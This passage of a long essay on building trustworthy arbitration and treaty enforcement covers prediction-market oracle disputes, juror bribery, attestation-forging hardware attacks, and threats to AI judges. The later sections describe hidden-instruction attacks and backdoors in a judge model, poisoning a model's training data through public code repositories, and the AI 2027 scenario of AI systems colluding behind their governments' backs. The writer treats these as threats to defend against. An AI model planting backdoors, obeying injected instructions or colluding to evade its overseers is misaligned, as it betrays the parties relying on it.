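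UMA now allows only listed addresses to propose outcomes on Polymarket, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*, although Polymarket's page says anyone can. The list began with 37 addresses, which belong to employees of Polymarket and of the company behind UMA, and to users with a record of accurate proposals. The restriction should reduce careless proposals, but it doesn't change who votes.

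Voters in the majority receive some of the minority's tokens. The rule is meant to reward honesty, on the theory that strangers can agree most easily on the truth. But a voter who expects the largest token holders to choose "yes" also has a reason to choose "yes", whatever the evidence.

### Three outcomes that traders dispute

In March 2025, UMA voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the Trump administration, although it hadn't. Traders had put about $7 million into the Polymarket contract on the question. One token holder reportedly used three accounts to cast about 5 million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own guidance, but refused refunds because it didn't consider this a market failure. The two governments signed an agreement on April 30, a month after the contract's deadline.

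The outcome was plainly wrong, and many traders called it an attack. But a holder with a quarter of the votes can't win alone, so other voters must have been careless, followed the large holder or had their own reasons. Nobody has publicly proved that the holder voted to win a bet.

The disputed Strategy contract was on whether the company, which holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31 but disclosed the sale only after the deadline, and the contract settled as "no" after a UMA vote.

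Two traders sued Polymarket on July 3. They allege that it breached its contract by retroactively adding a requirement for public confirmation by the deadline, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Polymarket's published rules forbid clarifications that change the fundamental intent of a question. The traders also allege false advertising and want triple damages, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*. Neither article mentions a claim that anyone bought votes. If the traders are right, the operator that interpreted the rules is at fault, and more honest voters wouldn't necessarily have helped.

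The largest of the three disputes was over a "permanent peace deal" between the United States and Iran. By June 15, 2026, people had traded more than $345 million on whether and when the two would sign one, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum that declared a permanent end to military operations but gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement.

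The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that the contract required a deal stating that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease". A careful reader could defend either answer under that wording. The deadline was June 15, and Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* dates the official signing to June 17. Public confirmation by both governments before the deadline would also have counted. UMA's voters chose "yes", although the losing bettors say the United States never gave that confirmation in time.

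One of those bettors, Omer Aganihu, calculated that seven holders had 50.3% of the votes cast by 565 people, and that all seven voted "yes". He also linked at least three accounts that had bet on "yes" to accounts that voted for it. These links deserve investigation, but Aganihu lost money on the result. While voting was still open, The Block reported that over 99% of the voting power supported "yes". If that share held, "yes" would have won easily without the seven, unless the other voters were following them.

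None of the three cases is proven manipulation. Better drafting would probably have prevented two of the disputes, for example by stating when evidence of a sale had to be public and whether an interim agreement counted.

The evidence that voters have conflicts of interest is stronger. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain records, which found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts and that in about one in five disputes at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest accounts held over half of the voting power. A prominent voter who admitted to voting on his own bets told the Journal that the only alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest".

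He has a point about expertise, since someone with money at stake will read the rules closely. That is a reason to let traders submit arguments, but they don't need a vote to do that.

### A bribe that may cost nothing

Rewarding voters for matching the majority creates another weakness. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described it in a 2015 blog post, *The P + epsilon Attack*. Suppose three jurors decide the oven dispute. Each earns $20 for voting with the majority and loses an $80 deposit otherwise. The supplier promises to pay $101 to any juror who votes for it, but only if the supplier loses the case. The table shows what one juror would gain or lose.

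| Juror's vote | Other two vote for the bakery | Other two vote for the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| For the bakery | Earns $20 | Loses $80 |
| For the supplier, without the bribe | Loses $80 | Earns $20 |
| For the supplier, with the bribe | Earns $21 | Earns $20 |

With the bribe on offer, a juror earns more by voting for the supplier if the other two agree with each other, whichever side they choose. If they split, the juror decides the case and earns $20 either way. If all three jurors care only about money, they will therefore vote for the supplier, who wins without owing any bribes.

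The supplier still has to convince the jurors that it would pay, so it might lock the money in a software contract that checks the votes and pays automatically. Locking up $101 is enough, because if the supplier loses, at most one of the three jurors voted for it.

Kleros pays randomly drawn token holders to judge disputes. It and other defenders of such systems reply that appeals make bribing jurors more expensive. In Kleros, each appeal roughly doubles the jury, and the final verdict determines which jurors in every round earn money or lose their deposits. If an appeal overturns a bribed verdict, the briber also owes everyone it persuaded in earlier rounds.

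| Jury that rejects the supplier | Jurors it may have to pay | Largest possible bill |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $101 |
| 7, after a bribed jury of 3 | 6 | $606 |
| 15, after two bribed juries | 17 | $1,717 |
| 31, after three bribed juries | 40 | $4,040 |
| 63, after four bribed juries | 87 | $8,787 |

Larger juries also make it more likely that someone reports the offer. Jurors could even use the offer against the supplier if just under half of them took the bribe and the rest voted for the bakery, though they would have to trust one another to keep to the plan.

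Appeals are only a partial answer. Even five rounds would put less than $9,000 at risk in a $20,000 dispute. The bribe is also as attractive to a juror on a jury of 63 as on a jury of three, so an appeal helps only if enough jurors refuse, either on principle or because they expect a corrupted court to make their tokens worthless. A permanently secret ballot would do more, because jurors who can't prove how they voted can't collect the bribe, but the public would find it harder to check for conflicts of interest.

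### Whether to decentralise

The best argument for a system like UMA or Kleros is that it has no single administrator whom an adversary can bribe, threaten or take to court. A court order against one juror doesn't decide the case. Public voting records also let outsiders check for misconduct. The Wall Street Journal could count conflicts of interest among UMA's voters, but outsiders can't easily do the same for a company that settles disputes internally, as Kalshi does.

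Anyone can openly buy votes by buying tokens. If the tokens usually used in a vote are worth $40 million, someone can outvote their holders by buying slightly more than that. The buyer can sell most of the tokens afterwards, so the main cost is the fall in their price. An existing large holder doesn't need to buy any. Voters are also often anonymous, in which case the only possible penalty is taking their deposits.

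Decentralised systems can also have powerful intermediaries. Sun and colleagues point out that whoever assembles the next block on a blockchain sees other people's transactions first and can insert their own before or after them. That person might also try to keep a challenge out of the blockchain until a two-hour challenge period has ended.

Kalshi's users at least know which company made the decision and which regulator supervises that company. For disputes between named companies, that accountability seems more valuable than having no administrator, if outsiders can inspect the decisions. A token vote makes more sense when the parties live under hostile governments or trust no common institution. Even then, the designer should bar voters from betting on the case, although this is hard to enforce against anonymous accounts.

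### How often people correct the machine

Human reviewers are likely to make different mistakes from the judge model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three AI models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. But a reviewer who reads the AI's draft before deciding is no longer independent of it.

Dratsch and colleagues measured this effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only 46% of the time.

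Reviewers can do better when they have information besides the software's output. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though overriding the software required a supervisor's approval. A technical fault had caused the software to display some incorrect scores. Besides the score, the workers could draw on the call itself and the family's records.

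Neither experiment involved arbitrators. The American Arbitration Association could provide better evidence by publishing how often its human arbitrators change the AI's draft. Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators*, a law firm's article from before the launch, notes that the association had given no sign that it would even tell parties whether the arbitrator changed the draft in their own case.

As with doctored evidence, a service can test its reviewers with deliberately wrong drafts, which it withdraws before anyone signs them. Suppose reviewers correct 45% of wrong drafts and mistakenly overturn 2% of sound ones. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, 7.3% of awards will still be wrong after review, a much smaller improvement than people might expect from "human oversight".

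Courts may also start to ask how much the human contributed. In 2026 a Canadian court set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* calls the decision apparently novel, and raises the questions of how much reliance is too much and how anyone could detect it if the award contained no obvious AI errors. A service can prepare for such challenges by recording which documents the arbitrator opened, how long the review took and what the arbitrator changed. It could also have the arbitrator write down a provisional verdict before seeing the draft, which would also make the review more independent.

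Unlike panels and routine reviews, an appeal involves a party who knows the facts and badly wants to find the error. In the oven dispute, the bakery could challenge the engineer's test of an empty oven. An appeal helps only if the award explains its reasons and the appeal can consider more than typing errors. The appeal should also go to a person or to a judge with different weaknesses, because the bakery will probably lose again if its appeal goes to the same model with the same form.

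### When someone can undo a decision

If nobody can reverse an award, every successful attack is permanent, but the power to reverse wrong awards also lets a captured reviewer reverse sound ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 awards are corrupt and reviewers correct half of them. If one reviewer takes bribes to overturn 100 sound awards, there are still 200 wrong outcomes, and the briber can pick the most valuable cases.

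Ethereum's users had to choose between these risks in 2016. The DAO, an investment fund run by a software contract, had raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. On June 17 an attacker exploited a flaw in the contract, which paid out a withdrawal before reducing the investor's balance. The attacker repeatedly requested another withdrawal before the previous one had finished, and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

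The contract's rules prevented the attacker from spending the ether for about four weeks. During that time, Ethereum's developers wrote new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim their money, and most of the network adopted the change on July 20. Some participants refused because they believed nobody should rewrite the ledger for any reason. They kept the original version running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, in which the theft was never reversed.

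Supporters of the reversal could point to thousands of investors who got their money back. Opponents argued that the fund had promised to follow its code, and that a community able to take ether from a thief could also take it from someone who was merely unpopular. Both sides had a valid point. The Ethereum community has used this power very rarely since. In 2018 it declined to restore about 514,000 ether that a faulty wallet program had frozen, and it didn't reverse the much larger Bybit theft in 2025.

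Without the four-week delay, the attacker could have sold the ether to innocent buyers, which would have made the reversal far harder. An arbitration service faces the same problem once a payment reaches a party that can spend it or go bankrupt. It should therefore do most of its review before payment, when it can correct a mistake without taking money back from anyone.

The service can also limit what a reviewer can do. If a reviewer can only send a case to a new, randomly chosen panel, an adversary who bribes the reviewer gets another attempt but not a guaranteed win. The service should allow only one or two new panels per case, or the adversary could keep sending the case back until a panel gives the desired verdict.

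### Matching the safeguard to the sum

A four-week delay would be far too long for a $50 refund and perhaps too short for a $3 million award. The hypothetical service with 10,000 disputes a year might use these rules.

| Sum at stake | When the money moves | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | Immediately | An auditor examines a random sample afterwards |
| $1,000 to $20,000 | After 14 days | Either party can appeal to a human arbitrator |
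| $20,000 to $100,000 | $20,000 after 14 days, the rest after an audit | A human arbitrator reviews every draft |
| Over $100,000, or anything irreversible | After a person has decided the case | Human arbitrators decide, and a second panel hears appeals |

Immediate payment suits small sums because occasional losses cost less than reviewing every payment. At 12% interest, a 14-day delay costs the winner of a $20,000 award about $92, which is little to pay for a chance to discover a forgery. The highest threshold is based on the earlier estimate that beating the system costs $100,000.

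Limits for each case don't stop an attacker who corrupts many cases at once, so the service also needs a limit on total payments. The service pays out at most $200 million a year, or about $550,000 a day. The software could stop at twice that daily amount, $1.1 million, until a person approves more. An attacker who gained control of the payments could then take at most $1.1 million before someone had to review the payments, whereas the Drift thieves emptied the main vaults in seconds.

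Parties will try to stay below the thresholds. A company with a $100,000 claim might file five claims of $20,000 to avoid review, so the service should add together claims that arise from the same contract. An attacker could also file many small claims to use up the daily limit and delay everyone else's payments. Reserving part of the limit for older awards would reduce the harm.

### Appeals as a way to stall

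A party that expects to lose an appeal may file one anyway to benefit from the delay. The supplier in the oven dispute would save little interest by delaying payment, but a bakery without an oven may not be able to wait for its $20,000. If the bakery accepts $15,000 now to avoid a six-month appeal, the supplier gains $5,000 without winning.

The service can remove most of this advantage by requiring the supplier to pay the full award into a neutral account before appealing, with interest for the bakery if the appeal fails. The service can also limit the supplier to one appeal, with a fixed deadline for the decision. If the bakery can offer security, the service might release part of the money early.

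High fees are a worse remedy because they also deter honest parties with little money. If each juror is paid $20, an appeal to 7 jurors costs $140 and an appeal to 63 costs $1,260. In a dispute over $500, the richer party could keep appealing until the other gave up. Kleros lets outsiders fund an appeal and rewards them if their side wins, which helps when the right answer is obvious enough to attract them.

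Delay can also cost bystanders money. On Polymarket, two challenges with bonds totaling $1,500 can force a vote and postpone a payout for four to six days. If the winners are owed $10 million, a five-day delay costs them about $6,800 in interest at 5% a year. A bond that rises with the amount at stake would discourage frivolous challenges to the largest contracts, but small traders would then need others' help to challenge a wrong outcome.

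Frequent litigants can profit from appeals even when they lose them. Suppose Northgate, the building company from the earlier example, appeals all 100 of the awards it loses each year, at $500 each, for a total of $50,000. If its reputation for appealing every loss persuades five customers to abandon claims of $20,000 each, it saves $100,000. The service should therefore count appeals by party as well as by case, and charge more to a company that keeps losing them.

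## Letting rival parties check that the system is untampered

The arbitration service's table of powers works only if both sides trust most of the five approvers. Two rival states may not agree on anyone to trust, and two companies may each suspect the other of having bribed the builder. Each party then has to check for itself that the enforcement system is the one they agreed on. The check mustn't reveal the secrets the system handles or let either side alter it. Building the system jointly, as Leskelä proposed for AI arbitrators, helps at the start, but the parties also need to know what is running years later.

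### Inspectors and hosts who suspect each other

Arms inspectors have faced this problem for decades. If they bring their own radiation detector, the host worries that it also records secrets about the weapon or the site. But the inspectors worry that a detector supplied by the host will show whatever the host wants.

The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment at Weapons Storage Areas* set out how inspectors could use their own neutron detectors under START I, the 1991 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

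1. Before the first inspection, the inspecting country hands over a sample of the equipment. The host has 30 days to decide whether to allow it.
2. When the working detectors arrive, the host has five days to examine them. It may partly take them apart while their owners watch, but it may not damage them.
3. The owners test the detectors again and leave them in the host country in tamper-proof containers that they supply themselves.
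4. At each inspection, the inspectors check the containers, choose one of the stored sets and test it with a radioactive source of known strength. The detector's sensitivity must be within 15% of its laboratory value.

The host's escort then operates the detector while the inspectors watch. The escort counts background neutrons at least ten metres from the missile or container, then sets the threshold at that count plus four times its square root. With a background of 400 neutrons, the threshold is 480. Random variation in the background would almost never produce a count that high. An object whose count is at or below the threshold needs no further inspection. The count reveals very little else about the object.

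New START, the later treaty between the United States and Russia, kept much of this approach. Russian experts inspected new American detectors for 30 days before approving them, according to Sandia Lab News. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* also let inspectors store equipment under their own locks and seals, which nobody could open unless both sides were present. Rivals can evidently agree on an instrument this way, but that doesn't prove nobody ever rigged one.

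### A detector that shows only pass or fail

Measuring a real warhead is harder, because the full readings would reveal details of its design. An information barrier is equipment that hides the readings and shows only whether the object passed. Since 2007, Britain and Norway have developed one that checks whether the ratio of two types of plutonium exceeds an agreed threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports tests on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012. The team also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in a language much closer to the processor's instructions, to learn which version would be easier to authenticate.

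The two governments still described the device as a research tool. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians playing inspectors learned so little about the building and the containers that they couldn't rule out a faked measurement. The barrier makes this problem worse because it hides the readings that might expose a rigged device.

Both sides also want to be the last to examine the device in private. To resolve this conflict, *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes that the two sides design the device together and that the host approve several identical copies. The inspectors then pick one copy at random for the measurement and take one or more others home to dismantle. The dismantled copies have never measured a warhead, so they contain no secrets.

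### What random selection achieves

If the host rigs one of ten devices and the inspectors dismantle one, they find the rigging 10% of the time. They also have a 10% chance of using the rigged device for the measurement. The table gives the results for ten devices, assuming that an inspector who dismantles a rigged device always notices the rigging.

| Devices rigged | Found, 1 dismantled | Used and not found, 1 dismantled | Found, 5 dismantled | Used and not found, 5 dismantled |
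|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 78% | 9% |
| 5 | 50% | 28% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the inspectors dismantle only one device, the host does best by rigging half the devices. If they dismantle five, it does best by rigging one. It still succeeds 10% of the time, because the inspectors never dismantle the device they use, but it gets caught five times for every success. If rigging costs almost nothing, a penalty of a fifth of the gain from cheating is then enough to deter the host, while the penalty has to equal the gain if the inspectors dismantle only one device.

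The parties can reduce the host's 10% chance of success by using more copies. With one rigged device among 50, the host succeeds 2% of the time. Dismantling the used device afterwards would expose the rigging every time, but the host may refuse because the device could still contain traces of the secret measurement.

The calculation assumes that the host can't predict which devices the inspectors will choose or swap devices after the choice. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that guarding the devices throughout could be cumbersome and expensive, and that how to carry out random selection in practice is poorly understood. They also assume that both countries want the agreement to succeed, which excludes the most dangerous kind of host, one that wants it to fail. If the agreed design has a flaw, all ten copies will share it, and comparing the dismantled ones with the design won't reveal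 it.

### The same checks for software

Suppose the building companies Northgate and Kestrel share a patent and owe each other royalties that depend on confidential project records. A judge model calculates the payments on a server in Kestrel's data centre. Northgate can check for tampering in five steps.

1. The companies list everything that affects a verdict, including the model's parameters (its weights), its instructions, the contract's rules and the software that runs the model.
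2. They write the fingerprint of each file into the contract. Nobody can work out the model's parameters from its fingerprint.
3. Each company's engineers turn the agreed source code into a working program on their own computers. If the build is reproducible, they get identical files, so neither company has to trust a program that the other compiled.
4. Northgate sends the server a random number. The server's processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement together with the number. This signed statement is an attestation, and the random number stops Kestrel from sending an old one.
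5. Northgate checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate, and the measurement against the agreed software. Only then does it send its records, encrypted so that only the attested software can read them.

While the judge works, the processor encrypts the server's memory so that Kestrel's administrators can't read or change it. As with the information barrier, the system releases only the result. Detailed reasons could reveal Northgate's costs, but without reasons neither company can easily appeal. An outside expert who has promised secrecy could read the reasons on behalf of both companies.

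Some of these steps are still incomplete in practice. Google signs the firmware for its protected cloud machines, so a customer can confirm that a machine runs Google's version. But according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes neither the source code nor a reproducible build, so the customer can't easily find out what the firmware does. The paper's author works at Ritual, a company that uses such hardware. Model weights are even harder to check, because retraining a large model would cost far too much, and tiny differences in the calculations would usually produce a different file anyway.

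Large models also run on graphics chips, which need their own attestation. With Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the customer checks one statement from the main processor and another from the graphics chip, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that when several of these graphics chips work together, the attestation can't yet cover the software that manages the links between them.

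### Forging an attestation for under $1,000

Northgate's check depends on a signing key inside Kestrel's server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, a way to steal such keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment costs under $1,000 and that a hobbyist could assemble it from second-hand parts.

When server processors encrypt their memory, the same data at the same address always becomes the same scrambled text. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this as a major root cause of the recent attacks. An attacker places a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket, records the scrambled text and learns which patterns correspond to which values. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity* says about 15. The attacker also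 needs control of the operating system, which Kestrel already has on its own server.

Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel key from a machine with every security update installed and used it to sign false attestations. They also presented a graphics chip's attestation from another computer as their own while running the work without protection. Kestrel could therefore run an altered judge and still send Northgate an attestation that passes its checks.

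Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, exploits the same predictable encryption with a module that redirects memory addresses, which lets the attacker change protected data as well as read it. The module costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that the attack made AMD's security processor certify a virtual machine that contained a backdoor. Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys.

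A quick repair is unlikely. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel told them that an update can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company's protection doesn't cover such physical attacks. Researchers often exclude them too. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), which proposes using this hardware to prove properties of large AI models, excludes tampering with memory connections and swapping graphics chips.

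### Who guards the server

If the chip can't resist tampering by its owner, it matters who owns the building where it is kept. Sakurai proposes that a trusted organisation sign a certificate for the unique identity number of each processor in its guarded data centres. A customer then checks that number against the one in the attestation, and this check adds about five milliseconds. This would stop Kestrel from passing off a machine in its own basement as one in a neutral data centre, but it offers no protection if the organisation that signs the certificates is the adversary.

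A neutral cloud company is therefore a better host than either party, but it must still obey a government. The United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, according to *Physical integrity*. These letters demand records and can forbid the recipient to tell its customers. The paper also suggests that a government could compel chipmakers to disclose signing keys, but calls this speculative.

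Alternatively, both companies could run the agreed judge on their own servers and compare the results. If Kestrel alters its copy, the payments won't match, and Northgate will notice without an attestation. But each server would then hold both companies' records, so a successful attack on either server would expose them all. *Physical integrity* notes that adding operators generally makes tampering easier to detect but secrets harder to keep. The companies would also have to make the model's random choices identical on both servers and use the same type of chip, or unaltered copies might produce different results.

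If secrecy matters, the arms-control procedure seems the better model. The companies could buy ten identical servers, pick one at random, send several others to their own laboratories, and lock the chosen one in a room that needs a key from each company. That would be excessive for a $20,000 dispute over an oven, but it could be worthwhile for royalties of $50 million a year.

### Why a matching fingerprint isn't enough

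A matching fingerprint, like a match with a saved copy, can't reveal a backdoor planted before the companies agreed on the model. The companies therefore have to examine the model before they record its fingerprint. They can use the methods used against planted data, but those methods have the same limits here.

The parties can also choose the model itself at random. Suppose they find five suitable models from different developers, record all five fingerprints and draw one by lot in public. If Kestrel has corrupted one of them, it has a 20% chance of getting the judge it wants. That chance is higher if several developers trained on the same planted web pages. The parties might also have to accept a slightly less accurate judge.

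Giving both companies the model would also let Kestrel rehearse its submissions on a private copy without changing the fingerprint. The companies could instead examine the model in a jointly guarded room, with a log of every question and a limit on how many they can ask. This makes rehearsal harder, but it also gives an honest examiner fewer chances to find a backdoor. I would accept that drawback only for a judge that reads free text, because an attacker would gain little from rehearsing against a judge that compares two numbers.

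### Hardware that holds its owner to a rule

A rival can use an attestation to learn what a chip is running, but the owner can still run something else tomorrow. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could prevent this. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which handles everything that enters or leaves the chip.

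The guarantee processor could confirm a claim without revealing the details behind it. For example, it could confirm that a country trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing. It could also enforce that limit by blocking any training run that would exceed it. If someone opened the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the signing keys and could permanently disable the chip.

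Because the memory sits inside the enclosure, an attacker couldn't simply slip a circuit board under a memory module, which is how TEE.fail worked. But the enclosure would have to withstand a government with years to work on it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. All the parties would also have to monitor the factories, since a manufacturer could build in a weakness before sealing the enclosure.

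The power to change the rule may be easier to attack than the enclosure. In the proposal, this power could belong to the chip's owner, a group of states or anyone in between. The guarantee processor could also require an update every three months or so and block the chip if none arrives. If any three of five states could approve an update, three acting together could rewrite the rule against the other two, or withhold approval until everyone's chips stopped. Removing updates altogether would prevent both attacks but would also make it impossible to repair flaws.

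*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why ordinary promises between states may fail here. A penalty that deters a country today may look trivial once powerful AI has made that country much richer and stronger. Its leaders and their intentions may also change. A rule built into a chip stays there when leaders change, but it helps less with a change in power, because a country that pulls far enough ahead could build new chips without the enclosure.

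### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building the rule into the AI's behaviour instead of the chip. A state's AI agents would follow its instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. Rivals would then need to know how the agents were built, but might not have to watch everything the agents did.

Verifying this would require all the checks described so far. Even then, a state could give the forbidden task to people or to an agent without the restriction, or divide it into harmless-looking pieces so that no single agent would recognise a violation. The article presents the idea as a framework with unsolved technical, legal and political problems.

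Even a faithful agent has to interpret the treaty. Suppose two states promise not to attack each other's power grids, and an official tells an agent to map the other side's control systems. The agent must decide whether this is the start of an attack or ordinary intelligence work. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the answer depends on the ordinary meaning of the words, their context, the treaty's purpose, and what the parties have since agreed and done.

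A state can influence much of that record. It could announce for years that mapping a grid is ordinary intelligence work, pay for legal commentaries that agree, and carry out small mapping operations that nobody protests. With AI, it could also produce commentaries in bulk. If an agent finds 40 independent commentaries that call mapping a violation and 360 planted ones that call it legal, nine out of ten commentaries support the state. The same texts could end up in the next model's training data.

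States have always tried to shape how treaties are interpreted, and much of this is legitimate, so banning it wouldn't work. The parties could instead agree on a closed collection of sources for the agent to use and record the collection's fingerprint. Either state could propose an addition, and any objection from the other would appear beside it. The agent should also treat 360 commentaries with the same sponsor as one opinion.

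A closed collection will eventually fail to cover some new technology. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses special tribunals for interpreting such treaties. The agents could refuse doubtful tasks until the tribunal ruled. But a rival could stall a state's agents by disputing the meaning of every clause, so the tribunal would need short deadlines and a way to dismiss weak objections.

### Institutions that could last for millions of years

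*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AI could make institutions far more durable than any that people have built. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It argues that an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any set of goals, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons, for millions of years.

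Their argument starts with how the goals are stored. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a file, and each digit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in a year. If the computer compares the copies once a year and corrects the odd one out, a digit is lost only if it changes in two copies in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it is about one in 100 quadrillion. Keeping the copies in different places also protects the file against fires and wars.

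A working AI's goals may shift as it learns, even if the original is stored perfectly. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original, which has had no chance to drift. That copy would need to learn about the current situation, and whoever briefs it could mislead it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and having them discuss the answer. A majority vote among systems with slightly different backgrounds could cancel out drift that is effectively random.

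These methods preserve the original system, including any bias it has. If the original judge secretly favours Kestrel, every perfect copy will too, and restoring a fresh copy will undo any training that removed the bias. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue intended goals. They suspect that enough time and effort could solve this problem, and they claim only that such institutions are feasible, not likely.

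Their argument that the institution could last millions of years also assumes that it has unchallenged economic and military power. It might then face no outside threat, but everyone else would have to fear whoever controlled it. The goals they list include doing whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. The same technique could preserve a fair court or a dictatorship, and they warn that a stable institution with badly chosen values could be an existential risk.

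An ordinary arbitration service has no such power and needs to last only as long as its contracts. It can still start each case with a fresh copy of the judge that has no memory of earlier cases, so a party can't influence later cases through material the judge read in this one. But a copy from 2026 won't contain information about tricks that people invent in 2030, so the service has to choose between an old judge with known weaknesses and a new one that somebody may have corrupted.

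### An enforcer with aims of its own

So far the adversary has been a person, a company or a state, but the enforcer itself could also have aims that none of the parties gave it. This happens in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. American and Chinese AI systems secretly pursue goals that their makers never intended. They negotiate a treaty for their governments and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. The governments think Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it serves the two AI systems that designed it and eventually turns on humanity.

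Mutual verification assumes that each party has at least one competent examiner on its side. The story shows how that assumption could fail, though it is not evidence that it will. The fingerprints could match and the hardware could work perfectly without protecting either government, because both relied on AI systems that were working toward the same corrupt result. Rivals may overlook the possibility that their experts have more in common with each other than with the parties they work for.

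The parties can reduce this risk by having people and simpler, well-understood programs do part of the examination, although these checkers may miss flaws that a more capable AI could find or hide. The parties can also give the enforcer little power. An enforcer that can only choose between two payments can do less damage than one that controls weapons or approves its own updates.

The parties also need a way to stop the enforcer. If either party can switch it off alone, the one that expects to lose will do so, and the commitment is worthless. If both must agree, a party that benefits from the enforcer's misconduct can keep it running. For an agreement backed by deposits, either party could be allowed to pause the enforcer while the deposits stay locked and human arbitrators take over the case. A party that cheated would then gain little from pausing except time. Nothing similar is available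 for an enforcer that controls weapons and can prevent people from pausing it.

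## Testing the defences and deciding whether they are good enough

Fingerprints and attestations can show that the agreed system is running, but not how well it resists attack. To learn that, the operator has to pay people to attack it and then judge how much their failed attempts prove about its security.

### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

The operator should define failure in writing before testing starts, or it will be tempted to explain away bad results. For the arbitration service with 10,000 disputes a year, failures could include a verdict that changes because of hidden text, a payment without a signed award, a leak of one party's records to the other, and a halt of more than a day.

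Suppose testers add a hidden instruction favouring the supplier to 100 case files, and the supplier wins 52 of them. The supplier may have deserved to win 50 anyway, so the total doesn't show how often the instruction worked. The testers should run each file several times with the instruction and several times without it, then count the cases in which the instruction shifts the verdict towards the supplier.

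Close agreement with people's judgments doesn't show that an AI judge is secure, though Al Masoud and colleagues say that measuring this agreement is a common way to validate one. A judge could agree with human arbitrators on 95% of ordinary files and still obey every hidden instruction. The testers should include honest files as well as attacks, because a system that rejected every document would pass every attack test.

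### Access for the testers

Each group of testers should start with the access that one kind of adversary would have.

| Adversary | What the testers get | What they might try |
|---|---|---|
| Party to a case | The right to file documents, and any simulator open to real parties | Win a case they should lose |
| Outsider with a side bet | Public information and a test sensor | Falsify a reading without triggering an alarm |
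| Insider | An ordinary employee's account | Get three approvers to sign an altered request |
| Supplier | The right to deliver a model update | Install a backdoor that the reference cases miss |
| State | All of the above, and months to prepare | Combine several methods |

The testers should also know how the defences work, since a real adversary may find out from a former employee.

Tests of the training process need a separate copy of the judge. One team could add 100 doctored awards to the copy's training data, and a second team could try to find them without being told what they contain. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models. They report that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, poisoned DeepSeek's R1 model by placing text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train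 it. The text let users bypass the model's safety rules.

### Letting testers adapt, and paying for results

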